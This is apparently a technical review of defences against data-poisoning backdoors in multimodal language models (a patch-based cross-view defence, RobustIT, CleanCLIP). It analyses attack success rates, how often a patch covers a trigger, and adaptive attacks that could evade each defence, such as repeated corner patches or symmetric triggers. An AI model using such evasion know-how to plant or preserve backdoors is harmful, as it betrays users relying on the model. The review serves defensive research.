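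Results on the other models are slightly worse. With the defence applied, ASR ranges from 32.8% to 60.4% on Otter and from 30.6% to 58.1% on BLIP-2. On Flickr30k it ranges from 32.3% to 60.8%. COCO and Flickr30k are both captioning datasets, although Fang and colleagues describe their experiments as covering two tasks. They did not test question answering, or any target output other than a single word.

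### Which attacks survive best

The six attacks rank in the same order in all four sets of results. Blended keeps the highest ASR, followed by BadNets, WaNet, LowFrequency, DualKey and InputAware. In their discussion, Fang and colleagues name Blended and InputAware as examples of triggers that remain harder to suppress. They are wrong about InputAware, which has the lowest remaining ASR in all four sets.

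BadNets is harder to suppress than WaNet and LowFrequency, which also fits poorly with the idea that the defence works by disturbing local patterns. A small perturbed patch can hide a BadNets trigger but not a warp or a low-frequency pattern, so BadNets should be easier to suppress if that idea were right.

A better explanation may be how easily a model learns each trigger. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* found WaNet and InputAware weaker than other visual attacks on MLLMs, because both were designed for attackers who can adjust the training. The study also reports the ratio of each attack's success after a change in the style of the training images to its success on the original images. At a 5% poisoning rate, those ratios imply an original ASR of about 99% for BadNets and Blended, 77% for DualKey, 70% for LowFrequency and 54% for InputAware. The triggers with the highest original ASR are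 also the ones that best survive Fang and colleagues' defence.

For the undefended models, Fang and colleagues report an ASR of 98.1% for InputAware and 98.9% for LowFrequency, far above what the earlier study implies for the same data and poisoning rate. They may have used stronger versions of these attacks, but they give no trigger sizes or strengths, so readers cannot check this.

Such details could affect the BadNets result too. In the supplement, the BadNets trigger is a 16 × 16 pixel square of random noise, pasted at varying positions. This square looks much like the noise squares that Fang and colleagues' defence adds to training images. If the team reused this trigger, their result may not carry over to a coloured sticker or a logo.

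A model attacked with DualKey may learn to respond to the trigger word alone, as LLaVA-1.5 did in *BackdoorVLM*. Fang and colleagues do not report the ASR for each key separately, so it is unclear whether the defence broke a link to the image, to the word or to the combination.

### The cost on clean images

On clean COCO images, the defence lowers OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 98.9 to 89.4, a loss of nearly 10%. On Flickr30k, the score falls from 86.6 to 78.5. Fang and colleagues call this degradation limited, but it is larger than the damage backdoors usually do to clean captions. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenFlamingo fine-tuned on LADD scored 87.2 on clean COCO images without an attack and between 86.1 and 89.9 under six attacks.

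Fang and colleagues report clean scores for Otter and BLIP-2 only with the defence (85.9 and 86.8 on COCO), so its effect on these models' clean performance is unknown. They nevertheless conclude that the defence does not significantly disrupt normal captioning.

These clean scores almost certainly come from models trained without poison, because there is only one clean row for each model and six attacks would produce six different poisoned models. The row therefore shows how much the defence reduces captioning performance when the training data is clean. A defender also needs to know how well a model captions ordinary photographs after training on poisoned data with the defence switched on.

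### Are poisoned models ever scored on clean images?

Fang and colleagues say they measure BLEU-4 and CIDEr on the clean test set. If that were true of the attack rows, the undefended BadNets model would have scored 1.5 on ordinary photographs. It would be unable to caption anything, and its owner would notice at once.

Other studies, by contrast, found that backdoor attacks had little or no effect on clean performance. In *VL-Trojan*, an attack that succeeded 99.8% of the time left OpenFlamingo's clean CIDEr at 87.2, the same as without an attack. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, used the Blended trigger on LLaVA-1.5 and reached an attack success rate of 100% on COCO, while clean CIDEr fell only from 137.8 to 136.8.

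The scores of 1.5 and 1.9 make sense if the captions describe triggered images. Fang and colleagues themselves, discussing BadNets on Flickr30k, attribute the model's failure to "the triggering conditions". A simple calculation supports this reading. Suppose that captions containing "banana" score zero and that all the others are as good as the defended model's clean captions, which score 89.4. With a BadNets ASR of 48.7%, the average should be

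0.513 × 89.4 = 45.9

and the reported score is 45.5. On Flickr30k, the same calculation for BadNets gives 36.9, and the reported score is 38.6. For Blended on COCO the match is looser, at 37.0 against 41.3.

Fang and colleagues present the rise from 1.5 to 45.5 as evidence that the defence restores normal captioning. The rise may mostly be another measure of the fall in ASR, because when fewer captions are about bananas, more of them match the photographs.

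The other four attacks do not fit this pattern. Without the defence, LowFrequency puts "banana" in 98.9% of captions of triggered images, yet the CIDEr score is 78.9. These attacks may insert the word into otherwise correct captions, as TrojVLM does. But Fang and colleagues do not mention using different kinds of target output, and in the examples in the earlier study's supplement, all six attacks replace the whole caption. For instance, the target output for a skiing scene with a LowFrequency trigger is a sentence about a banana that does not mention skiing.

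The other possibility is that these four rows, unlike those for BadNets and Blended, report results on clean images. If so, the defence raises each poisoned model's clean CIDEr by about 4 points, to between 78.0 and 84.6. A score of around 80 before the defence would still be surprisingly low, given how little poisoning changes clean captions elsewhere.

The paper therefore contains no figure that a reader can confidently take as the clean performance of a model that was poisoned and then defended. Such a figure is straightforward to report. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair models after training, and in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* they list clean CIDEr for every poisoned model before and after repair. For BadNets on LLaVA-1.5, the score is 120.7 before repair and 120.6 after.

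### What each penalty contributes

To separate the three penalties, Fang and colleagues added them one at a time, using BadNets on COCO.

| Training | ASR | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature consistency | 65.6 | 22.9 | 8.2 |
| Feature consistency and discrepancy | 53.7 | 35.5 | 12.3 |
| All three, including the entropy floor | 48.7 | 45.5 | 14.6 |

The ASR falls by 49.4 points, and feature consistency accounts for 32.5 of them, or about two thirds. The discrepancy loss accounts for another 11.9 points and the entropy floor for 5.0. These figures fit poorly with Fang and colleagues' description of the discrepancy loss as the core constraint that breaks the link between trigger and target.

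However, the order in which penalties are added affects how much each appears to contribute. In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of their training-time defence separately and together. The ASR was 81.9% with neither part, 8.0% with only the first, 3.3% with only the second, and 0.6% with both. If they had tested the second part only in combination with the first, it would have appeared to lower the ASR by 7 points, although it lowers it by 79 on its own. Fang and colleagues never tested the discrepancy loss or the entropy floor alone, so either might do more than their table suggests.

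They also did not train on the perturbed images without any of the penalties. Ordinary data augmentation might account for part of the 32.5 points, and this control would show how much.

The ablation does provide some evidence that the later penalties improve the captions themselves. If captions with "banana" again score zero, the remaining captions average about 67 with feature consistency alone, 77 with the discrepancy loss added and 89 with all three penalties, which is almost the same as the defended model's clean score. These are rough estimates from what appears to be a single run of each version. Fang and colleagues don't explain why the undefended model's ASR is 98.1% in the ablation but 98.9% in the main results for the same attack and dataset.

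ASR fell when the discrepancy loss was added, but this may be because the model learned to react to the disturbed patch. The fall therefore does not show that backdoored outputs amplify the loss's gradient.

Fang and colleagues also varied the weight of each penalty. Raising λ₁, the weight on feature consistency, generally lowers the ASR and improves the captions until the gains level off. Raising λ₂, the weight on the discrepancy loss, affects the ASR most directly, lowering it almost steadily, but caption scores dip slightly at the largest values. A small λ₃, the weight on the entropy floor, improves the captions, but larger values add little and can make the results fluctuate.

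They conclude that the method is insensitive to these settings, but they list the need to adjust the weights for different models and tasks as a limitation. This adjustment is difficult in practice because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so cannot tell which weights suppress the backdoor best. The defender could plant a known backdoor and tune the weights against it, hoping that the same weights work on the real one.

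### Comparison with older defences

Fang and colleagues compare their method with three others on a single attack, BadNets, using Flickr30k.

| Defence | ASR | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| STRIP | 88.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Entropy filtering | 79.6 | 21.7 | 7.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.3 | 29.4 | 9.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | 53.0 | 38.6 | 12.5 |

Fang and colleagues' method comes first by 18 points, but the comparison is weak. STRIP and Fine-Pruning were built for classifiers, and the table includes no defence designed for MLLMs, although the paper cites the one by Xun and colleagues. STRIP is a detector, so its ASR depends on how readily it rejects an input. A fair comparison also needs the share of clean images it rejects, which they do not report. For entropy filtering, they cite work on activation clustering, which groups training examples by a network's internal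 responses, so it is unclear which method they ran.

The caption scores add little here. They rise as the ASR falls, as they would for any defence tested on triggered images. The table has no clean scores for the three older methods, so it is unclear whether Fine-Pruning damages clean captions more or less than Fang and colleagues' method does.

The patch-based cross-view defence roughly doubles the training computation and needs somewhat more memory, whereas Xun and colleagues measured 14% more training time for their method. But the patch-based defence does not make the finished model more expensive to run, which matters more to a company that fine-tunes once and then answers millions of queries.

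### Lower poisoning rates and informed attackers

Fang and colleagues conclude that their defence works at very low poisoning rates and even in "single-sample-level backdoor scenarios", but they report results only at a 5% poisoning rate. That is about 1,160 poisoned examples, since 116 examples make up 0.5% of LADD in *VL-Trojan*.

They may mean one poisoned example per training batch rather than one in the whole dataset. In batches of 16, the size used in the supplement to the earlier study, a 5% rate gives an average of 0.8 poisoned examples per batch. This reading would fit the experiments, but it would describe an ordinary 5% attack and would not support their further claim that the defence is independent of the attack's scale.

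Repeating the BadNets test with fewer poisoned examples would reveal little about the defence, because the backdoor might not form at all. In *VL-Trojan*, BadNets succeeded on only 0.7% of COCO images at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. The attack that paper introduces would be a better test. It optimises the trigger against the model's image encoder, and its ASR exceeded 80% with 23 poisoned examples.

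Fang and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence. An attacker who can only contribute training data could repeat a small patch in all four corners of the image, so that a single perturbed square never hides every copy. The attacker could also vary the wording of the target output, since the discrepancy loss penalises predictions that stay the same across views.

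Independent researchers would find it hard to run these tests on the original system. Fang and colleagues withheld their code during peer review, saying they were still extending it, and promised to release the processed data and experimental protocols only after a journal accepts the paper.

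## Training that pulls the two views together

Fang and colleagues treat a backdoored output as abnormally stable under small changes to the image. Xun and colleagues instead argue that backdoors are brittle, because slightly changing a trigger's position, colour or word order can sharply lower the attack's success, while a clean model still describes a slightly recoloured photograph correctly.

RobustIT (robust instruction tuning) has two parts. A consistency loss pulls together the features of an original input and an altered copy, and an activation control switches off the most active channels in the adapter. Training changes only the adapter and the language model's word-embedding and decoding layers, while the image encoder and the core of the language model stay frozen. The defender needs neither clean data nor knowledge of the trigger.

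### The consistency loss

Let H(I) be the adapter's output for an image I, and E(q) the word embeddings of the instruction q. The function Aᵥ alters the image by colour jitter, which is a small random change of colour, and by horizontal flipping. The function Aₜ drops random words from the instruction and replaces others with synonyms. For one example, the intra-modal consistency loss is

L_imc = ‖H(I) − H(Aᵥ(I))‖² + ‖E(q) − E(Aₜ(q))‖²

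It gets its name from comparing image with image and text with text. Training minimises L_task + α·L_imc, with α = 2 in the best configuration.

The image term has the same form as the feature-consistency loss in the patch-based cross-view defence, but its second view comes from a flip or colour change that affects the whole picture, whereas the patch alters at most 5% of it. RobustIT also alters the instruction, so it may help against a trigger word. Because the loss compares adapter outputs, the second view need not pass through the language model. This probably explains why the consistency loss adds only about 153 seconds to a training run of 1,206 seconds.

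Minimising this loss makes the features of the two views more alike, for poisoned examples as well as clean ones. A model can achieve that by no longer encoding the trigger, which weakens the backdoor, or by learning to encode the original and altered triggers identically, which makes the backdoor more robust. Xun and colleagues say that the loss disrupts the model's ability to recognise the trigger consistently. But if both losses reached their minimum on a poisoned example, the model would write the target output for the original image and, since the altered image would have the same features, for that one too.

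Attackers can produce the second outcome on purpose. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, randomly flipped, shrank and padded poisoned images before training a small image classifier on them. Flipping test images cut the success rate of an ordinary BadNets attack from 100% to 1.1%, but the attack trained on transformed images still succeeded 100% of the time.

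RobustIT's low attack success rates suggest that its training does not produce a trigger feature that survives flipping and recolouring. A feature that responds to the trigger but changes whenever the image is flipped or recoloured raises the consistency loss, and it lowers the task loss on only one example in a hundred. Training may therefore drop the feature because that is easier than making it robust. Measuring the attack success rate on flipped and recoloured triggers after training would show whether this happens.

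Flipping also turns left into right and reverses any writing in the picture, which rarely matters for a one-sentence caption but can matter when the model answers a question about the image. The loss may not transfer directly to other models. These experiments use Otter, which has an adapter that compresses the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens keep their places in the image, so after a flip the loss would compare tokens from the left edge with tokens from the right edge unless the defender first put them back in order.

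### Switching off the most active channels

The second part of RobustIT is based on the observation that poisoned models have abnormally strong activations in the adapter. A feature vector has D coordinates, or channels, which RobustIT ranks as follows.

1. For each channel d, average the absolute activation over all images and positions in the batch, and put a minus sign in front: b_d = −mean|X_d|. A less active channel therefore gets a higher "importance".
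2. Update a running importance score with momentum β: g ← β·g + (1 − β)·b.
3. Keep the γD channels with the highest scores, which are the least active ones, and set the rest to zero.

With γ = 0.5, the mask removes half of the channels. If four channels have mean activations of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, it keeps the first two.

The printed equations do not make fully clear how to apply the mask, so anyone reimplementing the method has to guess. The text applies the mask to the adapter's weights, but the mask has the shape of the features. The final update rule also adds the masked weights to the updated weights, which, taken literally, would roughly double every retained weight at each step.

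A deeper problem is that the ranking uses the average over the whole batch, so it finds channels that are active in general, not channels that respond to a trigger. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0.5 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones. With 1% of the data poisoned, its average is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.595

The mask would keep this channel rather than an ordinary one with a steady activation of 0.9. The response to the trigger would have to exceed 40, about 80 times the clean level, to overtake the ordinary channel. Switching off half of the channels may still hinder a backdoor, but the formula gives little reason to think the mask picks out the channels that carry one.

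### Results on Otter

Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT on a version of Otter with a 1-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IT, a collection of 2.8 million image–instruction–response triples. They poisoned 1% of the examples with one of seven attacks. Five appeared earlier in this report: BadNets, Blended, SSBA (the sample-specific noise of ISSBA), TrojVQA (the DualKey attack) and VLTrojan (the optimised trigger from *VL-Trojan*). The other two are SIG, which adds a sinusoidal pattern to the image, and FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. The table shows the results on Flickr30k.

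| Attack | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, RobustIT | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, RobustIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| BadNets | 13.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| SIG | 26.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Blended | 90.6 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| SSBA | 84.8 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| FTrojan | 60.9 | 0.1 | 34.8 | 39.4 |
| TrojVQA | 99.0 | 0.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| VLTrojan | 97.2 | 3.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

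The fall is much steeper than in Fang and colleagues' experiments, where at least 27% of attacks still succeeded. On COCO, RobustIT reduces the ASR to between 0.4% and 1.1% for every attack. Models trained without poisoned data have an ASR of about 1%, so the remaining successes there are no more than the background rate.

The result for BadNets deserves little weight because the backdoor had barely formed, which left the defence little to remove. Without a defence, the attack succeeded only 13.9% of the time on Flickr30k and 15.6% on COCO. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang and colleagues trace this kind of attack failure to the frozen image encoder. An ordinary trigger hardly changes the encoder's features, so the adapter has to learn two different responses to nearly the same input. Their attack avoids this by optimising the trigger until triggered images form a separate cluster in feature space.

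BadNets is not always this weak at low poisoning rates. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* reports success rates of up to 97% for BadNets, Blended and a low-frequency trigger with 0.2% of a large training set poisoned. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, but that number is uncertain for RobustIT. Finishing three passes through 2.8 million examples in 1,206 seconds, with batches of 16, would require more than 430 updates a second, so the timed run must have covered far fewer examples.

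RobustIT has therefore not been tested against a plain patch that the model had learned well, the kind of trigger that still had an ASR of 48.7% under the patch-based cross-view defence. TrojVQA and VLTrojan are the closest substitutes, but Otter may have responded to TrojVQA's trigger word alone, as LLaVA-1.5 did in *BackdoorVLM*, and VLTrojan's trigger is optimised, not plain. VLTrojan also has the highest remaining ASR on Flickr30k.

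The caption scores almost certainly describe clean images, because undefended models that give the target output for over 90% of triggered images still have CIDEr scores close to that of the model trained without poisoned data. RobustIT raises CIDEr by 0.9 to 15.2 points under every attack, which is reasonable evidence that it does not harm captions in this setting.

The larger gain without an attack, from 36.1 to 54.1, is harder to believe. With 1% of the data poisoned, RobustIT's score never exceeds 41.3, although the same poisoning hardly affects ordinary training except under SSBA. Xun and colleagues also report the same RobustIT scores (18.0 for BLEU-4 and 55.3 for CIDEr) for two different tests, COCO with no example in the prompt and Flickr30k with one, so one pair may be a copying error.

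### What each part contributes

The ablation uses VLTrojan on COCO. Besides the attack success rates, it gives caption scores and training times for each version.

| Training | ASR | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.92 | 69.2 | 20.7 | 1,206 |
| Activation control only | 7.96 | 74.8 | 21.5 | 1,203 |
| Consistency loss only | 3.28 | 67.1 | 19.2 | 1,359 |
| Both | 0.58 | 74.4 | 20.7 | 1,373 |

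Used alone, the consistency loss lowers the CIDEr score by 2.1 points, but adding the activation control raises it by more than that. The consistency loss also accounts for nearly all of the 14% increase in training time.

These numbers vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the defence. Ordinary training has an ASR of 81.92% here but 99.1% in the main results for the same attack and dataset. Its CIDEr score of 69.2 is 21 points above the 48.0 scored by the model trained on unpoisoned data. Given this variation, the drop in ASR from 81.92% to 3.28% is still convincing, but the difference between 3.28% and 0.58%, or between CIDEr scores of 67 and 74, could be chance.

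Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation for the activation control. Xun and colleagues varied the momentum β, and their results for β = 1 match the "activation control only" row above except for one score, which differs by 0.1. When β is 1, the update rule becomes g ← g, so the importance score stays at its starting value and the model's activations during training cannot influence which channels the mask removes. If the two rows come from the same run, a fixed mask lowered the ASR to 7.96%. Removing a fixed half of the channels may hinder the backdoor simply by reducing the adapter's capacity. Training with a random mask of the same size would test this.

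The results at the other values of β are no clearer. The ASR is 1.10% at β = 0, rises to 24.58% at β = 0.1, and falls to 6.98% at β = 0.9. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 barely changes the running score, so the 23-point increase suggests that chance strongly affects the results.

Xun and colleagues do not separate the effects of the consistency loss's image and text terms, or those of flips and colour changes. Like Fang and colleagues, they also leave out a control with ordinary augmentation and no penalty on the features. It is therefore unclear whether pulling the two views together is necessary or whether showing the model varied triggers would be enough.

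### Fragile triggers and invariant outputs

The evidence that triggers are fragile comes mostly from small image classifiers. Li and colleagues trained two of them on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, with a 3 × 3 square as the trigger. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the trigger's grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

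Features behave similarly. In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, Chen, Wu and Wang measured the squared distance between a classifier's features for an image and for a rotated and distorted copy of it, the same quantity as RobustIT's image term. Features of poisoned images moved much further than those of clean images. Before the transformation, the features of poisoned images formed a tight cluster, whatever the images showed. Afterwards, they lay close to the features of images of the objects they really contained, as if the trigger had been removed.

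Chen and colleagues use this distance to sort the training data. They label the 5% of examples with the largest distances as poisoned and the 20% with the smallest as clean, and in most of their tests nearly all of these labels are correct. RobustIT minimises the same distance during training, which would gradually erase the signal that this sorting depends on, so a defender using both methods should sort first.

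The case for invariance also began with classifiers. In an example from *STRIP*, a model classifies a handwritten 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7, the attacker's target. It still predicts 7 when other digits are blended over the image. When the 8 has no square, the predicted label changes with almost every blend.

These findings are compatible because the changes affect the trigger differently. Blending leaves the square in place and visible, while a rotation or a flip can move or distort it. A backdoor can therefore keep working despite almost any change to the rest of the picture, but fail when the trigger itself changes.

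Attackers also have some control over how fragile a trigger is. In the TrojVLM experiments, Lyu and colleagues put the trigger at a random place in each poisoned image, and the attack still worked. For VLOOD, Lyu and colleagues tried triggers of several sizes in the centre, all four corners and random positions, and these changes had little effect on the attack's success. A model trained on triggers in many places does not need to depend on an exact position, so designers of defences that rely on moving the trigger should expect attackers to vary its position in training.

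### How often a random patch meets the trigger

Fang and colleagues' premise depends on how the model responds to a small patch at a random position. That response is informative only to the extent that the patch reaches the trigger, which depends on the sizes and positions of the two. Rong and colleagues describe a typical trigger as a black square at the centre of the image, with sides 1/16 the length of the image's shorter side.

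Take a square image with side 1, a centred trigger with side t = 1/16, and a square patch with area a and side s = √a. If the patch stays inside the image, its left edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − s. To hide the trigger horizontally, the left edge must lie between (1 + t)/2 − s and (1 − t)/2, an interval of length s − t. To touch the trigger, it must lie between (1 − t)/2 − s and (1 + t)/2, an interval of length s + t. The same holds vertically and independently, so

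P(patch hides the whole trigger) = ((s − t) / (1 − s))²

P(patch touches the trigger) = ((s + t) / (1 − s))²

| Patch area | Patch side | Hides the trigger | Touches the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| 3% | 0.173 | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 0.224 | 4.3% | 13.6% |

If all areas between 1% and 5% are equally likely, the patch touches the trigger in 8.2% of draws, including the 1.9% in which it hides the trigger. It misses the trigger in the other 92% or so.

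Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use nearly the same formula for a different purpose. Their defence classifies an image from one small block at a time, and they need to know how many blocks an attacker's patch can affect. The probability that an s × s block touches an m × m patch, measured in pixels, is (m + s − 1)² divided by the number of pixels in the image. Their blocks wrap around the image's edges, so every position is possible. With the sizes used here, their formula gives roughly 2.5% to 8%, so the treatment of the edges makes little difference.

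The result is the same for any trigger at least one patch-width from every edge, but a patch is far less likely to touch a trigger in a corner. If the patch must stay inside the image, it touches a corner trigger of this size in only about 0.5% to 0.6% of draws. It hides the whole trigger only if it lands exactly in that corner, which is one position out of more than 30,000 in a 224 × 224 pixel image. The BadNets trigger in the RobustIT experiments is a patch in a corner.

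When the patch misses the trigger, even an extremely fragile backdoor gives the same output for both views, because the trigger is unchanged. Any working backdoor with a small trigger would therefore show most of this invariance, so the invariance is little evidence of how the model would respond if the trigger changed.

The calculation also leaves it unclear how the feature-consistency loss works. Its effect is easiest to explain when the patch hides the trigger. With about 1,160 poisoned examples, the patch would hide the trigger in about 22 of them in each pass through the data and touch it in about 95. In the ablation, this loss alone lowered the ASR from 98.1% to 65.6%. A few dozen informative pairs may be enough to cause that drop, or it may come from a more general effect of training on disturbed images.

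### Local and global triggers

A random patch seldom covers a local trigger, but when it does, it removes the trigger entirely. A larger patch would cover the trigger more often, but to hide the centred square in half of all draws, it would have to cover about 20% of the image, enough to hide many of the objects that a caption should mention. Flips and colour changes affect the trigger in every image they alter, but they leave it present in another form, which the model may also learn.

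Some local triggers do not change under these operations. A black square at the exact centre looks the same after a horizontal flip, and multiplying an image's brightness leaves black pixels black. In Li and colleagues' tests, flipping did not weaken an attack with a symmetrical trigger, which succeeded 95.6% of the time before flipping and 95.7% after. An attacker who knows about RobustIT could choose such a trigger with no extra effort, but Xun and colleagues did not evaluate an attack of this kind. Adding small random shifts or rotations to the altered views would make the attack harder, although a trigger trained at many positions and angles could still work.

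A patch leaves a global trigger, such as a faint second picture, almost intact, so the output will look the same wherever the patch falls. A flip or colour change alters the whole trigger. The patch-based defence should therefore be weak against Blended and RobustIT should be strong, and the results agree. Under the patch-based defence, Blended keeps the highest ASR of Fang and colleagues' six attacks, at 58.6% on COCO, while RobustIT lowers Blended's ASR from 95.4% to 0.9%.

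Coverage is not the whole explanation. WaNet and the low-frequency trigger are also global, yet the patch-based defence suppresses them better than it suppresses BadNets. The two studies are also only roughly comparable, because the defences faced different poisoning rates, training data and versions of each attack.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers who plant their own backdoor know where the trigger is, so they can change the trigger and the rest of the picture separately. The test needs one MLLM, trained without a defence, in which a patch attack succeeds nearly every time. The patch should be asymmetrical and off-centre, so that a flip changes it.

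| | Rest of the picture unchanged | Rest of the picture flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger unchanged | The ordinary attack | Flip the clean photograph, then add the trigger in its usual place |
| Trigger flipped | Add a mirrored trigger on the opposite side | Flip the whole triggered image |

If the attack is fragile because the trigger is damaged, it should succeed in the top row and fail in the bottom row, whatever happens to the background. If the fragility comes from the model's response to an unusual picture, the attack should also fail in the top right cell. For a global trigger, the researchers can flip the photograph before blending in the second picture, or flip the second picture alone.

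The patch premise needs a similar test that places a patch of fixed size beside the trigger, over half of it, or over all of it. The coverage explanation predicts that the model will still produce the target output when the patch is beside the trigger, but not when it covers the whole trigger. Putting the same patches on clean images would show how much ordinary captions vary. Recording the model's attention during these tests would show whether it still focuses on the trigger when the output changes.

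These measurements describe a backdoor that has already been learned. To find out why the defences work, researchers would have to train with the same feature-consistency loss and vary only the second view. One version would always place the patch beside the trigger, another would always place it over the trigger, and a third would use flips and colour changes. A control would include the altered images but no consistency loss. If a patch that never touches the trigger lowers the ASR as much as one that always hides it, the patch-based defence does not depend on hiding the trigger. Each version would need several runs, because Xun and colleagues' two figures for undefended training under the same attack differ by 17 points.

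## Augmented views and patch alignment in image–text encoders

CleanCLIP, a 2023 defence for contrastive image–text encoders, is a forerunner of RobustIT's consistency loss. The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image and a caption into separate vectors rather than generating text, and its training makes the two vectors similar when the caption belongs to the image. Many MLLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP's image encoder, so a backdoor in CLIP can reach them before any fine-tuning.

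### How a trigger binds to a caption

Take a batch of N image–caption pairs, and let uⱼ and vⱼ be the image and caption vectors of pair j, scaled to length 1. CLIP's training minimises

L_CLIP = −(1/2N) · Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ/τ) ) ]

The first term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when a caption is closest to its own image. The number τ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. To classify a photograph, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's.

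An attacker adds a trigger to a few images and replaces their captions with "a photo of a banana". The images have only the trigger in common, so the model can most easily match them to their captions by placing every triggered image near the banana captions. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. It classified 99.94% of test images with a patch trigger as bananas. With only 75 poisoned pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, it still classified 95.26% as bananas. Patch attacks on MLLMs usually need a far higher poisoning rate.

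Bansal and colleagues measured the squared distance between the vectors for each image and a copy with a blended trigger. The average was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned one, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19. In the poisoned model, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, far even from photographs of real bananas.

### CleanCLIP's loss within each modality

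CleanCLIP fine-tunes the poisoned model on pairs known to be clean. It keeps the loss above and adds a second one that compares images with images and texts with texts. If ũⱼ and ṽⱼ are the vectors of altered copies of image j and caption j, the added loss is

L_SS = −(1/2N) · Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·ũⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·ũₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(vⱼ·ṽⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vⱼ·ṽₖ/τ) ) ]

and the total is λ₁·L_CLIP + λ₂·L_SS. The altered images have changed colours or distorted shapes, and the altered captions have changed words. RobustIT only pulls two views together, whereas this loss also pushes different images apart, so the model cannot lower it by giving every image the same vector.

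Bansal and colleagues tested each loss separately on the patch trigger, using 100,000 clean pairs. Accuracy is the share of clean ImageNet photographs that the model classifies correctly. It is low because 3 million pairs is little data for CLIP.

| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94 | 19.06 |
| Image–text loss only | 99.8 | 18.49 |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.9 | 13.05 |
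| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46 | 18.10 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects the backdoor because clean pairs never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken its link to the banana captions. The within-modality loss also uses no triggered images, but it forces the image encoder to reorganise its vectors, without reference to captions, around features that still identify a picture after its colours and shapes have changed. This removes much of the alignment between images and text, including the trigger's link to the captions. Adding the image–text loss restores the correct alignment from clean examples. After CleanCLIP, the average distance between an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the clean model's 0.4.

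The clean data matter as much as the loss. When Bansal and colleagues used the same two losses to train from scratch on poisoned data, the ASR stayed at 90.72% for the patch, 99.16% for the blended trigger and 88.42% for WaNet. This is probably because the model can match the two views of a triggered image by encoding the trigger the same way in both, as it can with RobustIT's loss. The loss pushes two triggered images apart only if they are in the same batch, which happens in about one batch in 500 when batches hold 128 pairs and 1,500 of the 3 million pairs are poisoned. The same problem could affect any view-based defence that trains on poisoned data, as both RobustIT and the patch-based cross-view defence do. RobustIT's low attack success rates show that the approach can work on poisoned data, although RobustIT trains far fewer of the model's weights.

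Patches are the hardest triggers to erase with little data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, CleanCLIP left the patch's ASR at 53.00%, compared with 5.9% for the blended trigger and 0.16% for WaNet. Fine-tuning on clean pairs from COCO instead of the original collection cut accuracy from about 19% to 15%. The model lost a fifth of its correct answers, though Bansal and colleagues call the loss minor.

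They also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Applying CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

### Attacks that survived CleanCLIP

The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes CleanCLIP as one of the first defences designed for these models, and later researchers have used it as a standard baseline. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) and *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) each repeated the experiment on OpenAI's CLIP with the same numbers of clean and poisoned pairs. The table shows the ASR that remained after CleanCLIP.

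| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.79 | 19.4 | 17.13 |
| Blended | 0.25 | 8.11 | 18.43 |
| WaNet | 11.10 | 26.47 | 14.24 |
| TrojVQA | 85.64 | 45.78 | 44.30 |
| BadCLIP | 89.70 | 94.44 | 89.60 |
| BadCLIP++ | not tested | not tested | 99.98 |

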